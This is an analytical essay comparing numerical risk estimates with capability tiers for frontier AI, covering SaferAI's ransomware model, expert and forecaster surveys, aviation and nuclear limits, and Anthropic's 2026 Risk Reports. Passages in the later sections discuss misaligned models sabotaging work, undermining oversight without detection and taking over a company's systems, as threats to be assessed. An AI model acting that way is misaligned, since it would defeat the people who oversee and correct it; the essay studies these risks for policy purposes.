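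SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them privately. With ten inputs and five levels of ability, each expert had to make about 50 estimates. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's forum post about the project, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

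For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates by playing five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. To test this method, SaferAI also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

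The simulation drew 100,000 samples, taking all the inputs in each sample from the same expert so that one person's optimism or pessimism carried through the whole calculation. With the simulated experts' answers, it gave these annual losses for the ransomware scenario:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
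| Models that solve nearly everything in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is not comparable to the $102 million without AI, because one is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the other is a product of best guesses. SaferAI compared averages from the simulations and found that AI increased the risk. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

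The top of the October 2025 range is about 200 times the bottom. The range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so losses in individual years could vary even more. The range is also out of date. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and current models such as Astra are far better at hacking.

The October 2025 models increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. This lowered the averages, so part of the fall comes from the method rather than from any expected effect of AI.

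SaferAI warned against using the figures directly for decisions. The models assume that defenders do not improve and that attackers can bypass every safeguard, though SaferAI said it could add a factor for the chance that safeguards work.

### From a test score to a chance of success

The hardest step is deciding how much a benchmark score should change an attacker's estimated chance of success. Nobody has data that directly link benchmark scores to attackers' success, so this step depends on expert judgement.

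An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), tested this step alone. Cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group, having already tricked its way into a large company, could create and deploy malware there. They started from a 25% chance without AI. They thought the models of the time would raise it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

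Much of that last range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems. For a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts left in the first group estimated a 55–60% chance of success, and the two left in the other group both said 33%. (The researchers had excluded two people who misunderstood the question.)

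If every other stage stayed the same, raising this one from 25% to 33% would increase the total risk by about a third, and raising it to 60% would more than double it. Both groups saw the same benchmark task and did not disagree about what the model could do. The researchers concluded that more tasks of this kind would not help and recommended tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

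Such trials measure the change in success rate directly. The RAND paper *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to hacking. But when success is rare, a trial needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, as in the pathogen example, it would need more than 750 people in each group. About 90 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% at a single stage. So dividing an attack into stages makes the change easier to measure as well as to estimate.

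Trial results apply to one model and soon go out of date, while a benchmark is cheap to run on every new model. A company could run both on the same model, then use later models' benchmark scores to update the trial's result. Experts would still have to judge how far the relationship between benchmark scores and trial results holds for stronger models.

Even a good trial result is only one input to a risk estimate. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how an assessor might use such a result. It supposes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Using past cases and expert judgement, it estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year,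 which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A trial could measure the 10-point increase, but not how many graduates would want to cause an epidemic.

### Asking for the total directly

One commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that dividing the problem into stages was the best approach, and suggested describing a model's abilities to experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. These experts can allow for effects that a fixed chain of stages leaves out, such as criminals attacking more often because attacks have become profitable, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses.

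If the higher success rate in the pathogen example led twice as many groups to try, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year instead of 400. SaferAI conceded that treating the inputs as independent was a limitation, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question may lead each of them to picture a different scenario. Splitting the estimate into stages also shows where people disagree and which defences would help most. SaferAI hopes to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones, which seems the best way to settle the argument.

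### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

A company or regulator can also run the calculation in reverse, starting with the most risk it would accept, as Campos and colleagues proposed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this limit a risk threshold. For example, a regulator might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. Most frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which don't specify how much harm is acceptable.

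Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose the limit in the pathogen example is 100 added expected deaths a year. With two attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the model may raise the success rate by at most half a percentage point, so the capability threshold would be a success rate of 1.5%. If safeguards kept the model from 80% of the groups, the company could allow a rate of up to 3.5%. A framework could use 1.5% and 3.5% as tier boundaries and require strong safeguards between them.

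This would give a tier boundary a stated reason, but the boundary would be only as certain as the other inputs. The threshold without safeguards would be 6% if 0.2% of the groups tried each year instead of 2%, and 1.05% if 20% tried.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable because it wants to release the model, and would help society spend money on safety more consistently. But AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, which Koessler and colleagues think is ultimately a job for regulators. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates became more reliable.

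GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* shows how a risk model can identify a capability worth testing for. It concludes that the main obstacle to a highly destructive worm is developing exploits that spread through widely used software without any action by the victim. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the added damage would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. A company that considered this unacceptable could set its cyber threshold at or slightly below that level of ability.

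### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that before American nuclear regulators used probabilities, they argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core could breach the barriers of a large reactor, so regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the risk in 1975, and partly rejected its findings four years later after heavy criticism. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with events of that kind.

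| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

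A billion flight-hours is more than 114,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody could check the aviation limit by watching one aircraft. Engineers instead count how often individual parts fail in tests and in service, then calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a crash. Nuclear engineers do the same with pumps, valves and backup power supplies. They can also compare their totals with real accidents. For example, 400 reactors that only just met the American limit would average one damaged core every 25 years, so a much higher rate would show that the estimates were wrong.

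AI assessors have little data of this kind. Murray and colleagues note that few records connect AI systems to actual harm, although the lack of recent biological attacks does limit how high the risk without AI can be. That limit is loose, since 30 years without an attack would still be compatible with a yearly chance of almost 10%. That record also comes from a time when attackers did not have the new model. Unlike valves, attackers can change their plans when a defence works, and companies may replace a model before anyone has collected much evidence about it.

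Ransomware is common enough that some estimates can be checked against real payments. SaferAI scaled the payouts in its model up to all ransomware crews and got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. This is a rough check of the estimates for attacks without AI, and it assumes that members of every crew earn about the same. SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates of AI's effect with real incidents.

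## Are numerical estimates more reliable than tiers?

A numerical estimate has to meet the same standards as a tier. A second group of experts should reach a similar figure, a small change in the question should not alter it much, and later events should be consistent with it.

Numbers often look worse on the first of these tests because they reveal disagreements that a tier hides. If one expert puts a risk at 0.2% and another at 4%, they differ 20-fold, yet both might call it "low". A fairer test is whether both estimates lead to the same decision. If strict safeguards start at 1%, only the second estimate would trigger them, even if both experts call the risk "low". If safeguards start at 5%, neither estimate would.

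### How far experts disagree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the participants debated threats to humanity for months, with prizes for good arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed.

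In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), FRI also asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, gave different respondents different versions of a question about extinction.

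| Study | Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| | | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| FRI follow-up | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | The worried group | 20% |
| | | The sceptics | 0.12% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | AI researchers | 5% |
| | Humans' inability to control AI causes it | Other AI researchers | 10% |
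| FRI biosecurity study | An epidemic in a given year, without more capable AI | Biosecurity and biology experts | 0.3% |
| | The same, if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | The same | 1.5% |

The two groups' estimates in FRI's follow-up still differed about 167-fold at the end. FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap is larger than usual, but eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow it. The groups agreed about much of what would happen by 2030. They disagreed mainly about the decades after that, which no test of a current model can settle.

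Wording also affected the estimates in the survey of AI researchers. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. The question about losing control probably drew higher estimates because it reminded people of a specific danger. This twofold effect is still small compared with the differences between groups.

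The biosecurity study is the most useful of the four for setting safeguards because its experts estimated how much a particular ability would change the risk. They also estimated that screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting AI models against misuse would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. An expert could be wrong about the starting risk and still be roughly right that AI multiplies it by five and that safeguards remove most of the increase.

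In SaferAI's pilot, two discussion groups considered something even narrower, one stage of one cyberattack, and their final estimates differed by less than a factor of two. People may agree more about events they can picture in detail, which would explain this pattern, but these studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

### Checking estimates against events

Some of forecasters' shorter-term predictions about AI have been checked against what happened. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Most of the biosecurity experts did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

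Both groups were wrong in the same direction, which is worrying for anyone who relies on expert estimates of when a danger will arrive. But these results are weak evidence of whose estimate of catastrophic risk is better. FRI scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how high they put the long-term risk.

Nobody has been able to check the estimates of large-scale harm, and doing so would take a very long time. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the first estimate, but only by a factor of 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012. After ten such years, the evidence would favour it by 1.13 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 190 years, and the AI models would be obsolete long before then.

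A tier based on capability is easier to check. If a company rates a model below High and outsiders then use it to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies, the rating was probably wrong, and everyone can find that out within months.

### What readers make of words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

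The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, tried to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested the definitions in the 2009 study that produced the range of 43% to 99% for "very likely". Readers tended to interpret every term as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely.

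Readers' interpretations of the IPCC's probability terms came closer to the official definitions when the numbers were in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", than when the terms were defined only elsewhere in the document. Readers also distinguished better between one term and the next. Budescu and colleagues reported these results in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), which repeated an earlier comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages.

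These experiments measure one kind of reliability, how well a reader recovers what the writer meant, but not whether the writer was right. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman and colleagues, 2018) tested that with 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasts to the nearest verbal category, such as those American intelligence agencies use, made them less accurate, so the fine differences between numbers contained information. However, such events are much more common than AI catastrophes, and forecasters who learn their results every few months have a chance to improve.

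### Words and numbers in Anthropic's Risk Reports

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised Risk Reports that would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the policy itself doesn't require Anthropic to estimate a probability. For each danger, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

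The ratings are in words. The summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates four dangers:

- Sabotage by AI models: "very low but not negligible"
- Automated research: "very low"
- Known chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
- New chemical and biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"

That report uses numbers only to explain the scale of a threat. Anthropic prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by roughly half, but the report doesn't give the baseline probability, so readers can't calculate the absolute increase.

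The August edition comes closer to a calculation. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary, explains, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models, after safeguards. It then divides the total by type of misalignment and treats each part as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

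This is the same kind of model that SaferAI built for ransomware, but Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its estimates in words. For example, it describes severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means a chance of 1% to 10%, and the second means that 25% to 50% of the harm would get through, multiplying the two gives 0.25% to 5%. That 20-fold range does not yet account for how large the harm would be.

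Numbers would also show how much the conclusion depends on a single assumption. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. According to thezvi, the company accepts that many of its other arguments would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is false, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if it is true and 5% if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.59%, and about 85% of that comes from the chance that the assumption is false, so a reader would know to examine that argument first.

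### The same word for a changing risk

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk during 2026 show how little a word can track.

| When | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
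| August | Models in use in mid-July | Low |
| After August | Claude Fable 5.1 | Low |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen, but the rating stayed at "very low", so readers could not tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tripled. In June, the summary mistakenly gave a different rating from the body of the document, and Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. People mistype numbers too, but a reader who noticed the two ratings could not have judged how serious the discrepancy was.

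The August change is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web, but it raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It gave the same reason when it assessed Fable 5.1.

Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a rating. Suppose Anthropic's middle estimate of a risk is 0.1%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 0.5%, and the incidents then widen the range to 0.005% to 2%. If the estimates follow a log-normal distribution, the middle estimate is still 0.1%, but the average rises from about 0.16% to 0.52% because the range now includes much higher values. If Anthropic had published the middle estimate, the average and the range, readers could have seen that only the uncertainty had grown, whereas the move from "very low" to "low" could also have meant that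 the middle estimate had risen.

Anthropic also retroactively revised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Correcting a past rating is good practice, and few companies do it. But because neither term is defined, nobody can tell how large the original error was.

### What outside reviewers said

METR's complaints about the Risk Reports mostly concern the arguments. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on sabotage clearly, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. Its criticism of the "very low" rating for automated research, described earlier, was similar. METR published that review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

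Using numbers instead of tiers would not have fixed those arguments, because a staff survey too badly designed to support "very low" cannot support 0.1% either. It would have made the disagreement easier to locate, however. METR and Anthropic have both called the risk from automated research "low", but they may have very different probabilities in mind.

Thezvi argued that the overall misalignment risk in August was at least "low" and was inclined to call it "medium". Because these terms have no strict definition, this could be a disagreement about how large the risk is or about what the words mean.

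Another obstacle to publishing numbers is that a company's staff disagree. For automated research, Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". But the company could publish numbers without consensus by asking 20 of its staff for private estimates and publishing all of them. The IPCC's authors and SaferAI's experts could not easily convey all their estimates with a single word. If the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, that would be alarming but useful to know.

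Numerical estimates need to specify a precise event and period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one employee's estimate. That estimate is compatible with Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk, because the rating covers only the company's present models, while the estimate is presumably about future ones.

Numbers would not make the reports independent either. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In August the company added a review by its own model, Mythos 5. The review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of the conflict of interest.

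### Objections to numbers

The most common objection to numerical estimates is false precision. A figure such as 0.59% looks like a measurement even when its author guessed every input, and readers may remember the figure and forget the guesses. The author can address this by rounding it to "about 0.5%" and giving a range, which conveys doubt better than a word does. SaferAI's ransomware estimate for the models of October 2025 had a 200-fold range, which makes the uncertainty obvious. If a range is too wide to settle a decision, the evidence is insufficient, and choosing a tier would only conceal that.

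A second objection is that AI catastrophes have no base rate, the record of past frequency an insurer would start from. Defenders of numerical estimates reply that some stages on the path to harm do have data, and that critics can challenge each input separately. This approach works fairly well for ransomware, but badly for pandemics, where the number of would-be attackers is almost unknown, and worse for the takeover of a company's systems by its own AI. For those two dangers the estimate is mostly opinion, and the gap between 0.12% and 20% shows how widely opinions can differ.

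The most serious objection seems to be Koessler and colleagues' point that a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. It can do so without lying. If its risk model multiplies five inputs and the company lowers each by a fifth, the estimate falls by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although each input still looks reasonable.

NASA's estimates of the space shuttle's risk followed the interests of the people making them. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million on the managers' estimate and about 39% on the engineers'.

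The case also supports using numbers. Feynman could see that the two groups disagreed 1,000-fold, and anyone can now determine which was closer. Neither would have been possible if both groups had written "low". A company can bias a tier as easily as a number, by reading "hardened" strictly or giving more weight to a failed test, and this is harder to trace than a changed input. The remedy in both cases is to have someone with no stake in the release choose the inputs or apply the threshold.

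### What tiers do better

Tiers are better than numerical estimates for making promises. If a company promises strict safeguards for any model that can break into hardened systems, its staff can plan for them and outsiders can tell when they are due. A promise to keep the yearly risk below 1% is easier to escape, because the company can revise the estimate's assumptions about attackers and defences when the decision is due. Astra's experts could watch it take control of an operating system without estimating how many criminals would want to do the same.

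Crossing a tier can also send a clearer signal. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused development because it could not meet its own requirements, the pause would have been credible evidence that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified the release anyway would get the same reaction.

These advantages last only as long as the company keeps the promise. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but argues that they should honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

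Tiers are also quicker. SaferAI's human experts spent eight weeks on one scenario, and a developer may finish a new model in that time. A company could not repeat this work for dozens of scenarios before every release, although it could update an existing estimate much faster than it made the first one.

### A tier with a probability

A company could publish a probability beside every tier, as suggested earlier for models that are "not ruled out", and keep the tier as the trigger for safeguards. The number would be the probability that the model has passed the threshold, which is easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe because it doesn't depend on what other people intend to do with the model. If two evaluators estimated 4% and 6%, a 5% cutoff would put the model in different tiers, but readers would see that the evaluators almost agreed.

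Outsiders could also score the probabilities once later tests had established which models had crossed the threshold. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, with lower scores being better. If a company gave ten models a 20% chance each and two turned out to have crossed, its score would be 0.16.

| What the company published | Brier score |
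|---|---|
| 20% for every model | 0.16 |
| "Below", read as 0% | 0.20 |
| "Reached", read as 100% | 0.80 |

Ten models are far too few for a firm conclusion, but each release and each domain would add to the record. It would take years rather than centuries to learn whether outcomes that a company rated 5% likely happened about 5% of the time.

This scheme fails if the threshold is vague. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a clarity test, which a question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking what the words meant. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold would fail, because someone who knew everything about Astra would still have to ask how many systems count as "many". A published probability of 70% might then reflect doubt about the model, the wording or both, so the company would have to make the threshold more precise first.

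### A score with a fixed action point

Another approach is to publish a continuous measurement and commit in advance to act when it reaches a set value. American hurricane forecasters, for example, report the wind speed as well as the category, so the public can see that a storm with winds of 129 miles per hour is in Category 3 but only one mile per hour short of Category 4. The category can still mislead, because it ignores flooding, which often kills more people than the wind.

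Anthropic has the beginnings of such a scheme for automated research. Its August report includes CoBench, a test of whether a model can find the causes of past problems in the company's own research. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could fully replace its research staff. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

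Readers learn much more from these scores than from "below the threshold," but the scores need careful interpretation. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowers that model's score relative to the others. Developers may also learn to do well on any test that has consequences. A company would have to replace the problems regularly and show that a score of 85% meant the same on the new set as on the old one.

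Several thresholds for action would be better than one. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. For example, a company might start building stronger security at 65% and have it ready by 75%.

Tiers and numerical estimates can also be used together. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress is a doubling, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. Suppose that the standard error is 0.2, and that Anthropic had promised to act as soon as there was a 5% chance that the true figure was above two. It would then have had to act at an estimate of about 1.67 (2 − 1.645 × 0.2), well before anyone had to decide whether 1.97 counts as "not yet". With half the standard error, it could have waited until about 1.84. The rule would therefore give companies a reason to measure more accurately,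 provided that someone else checked their estimates of the error.
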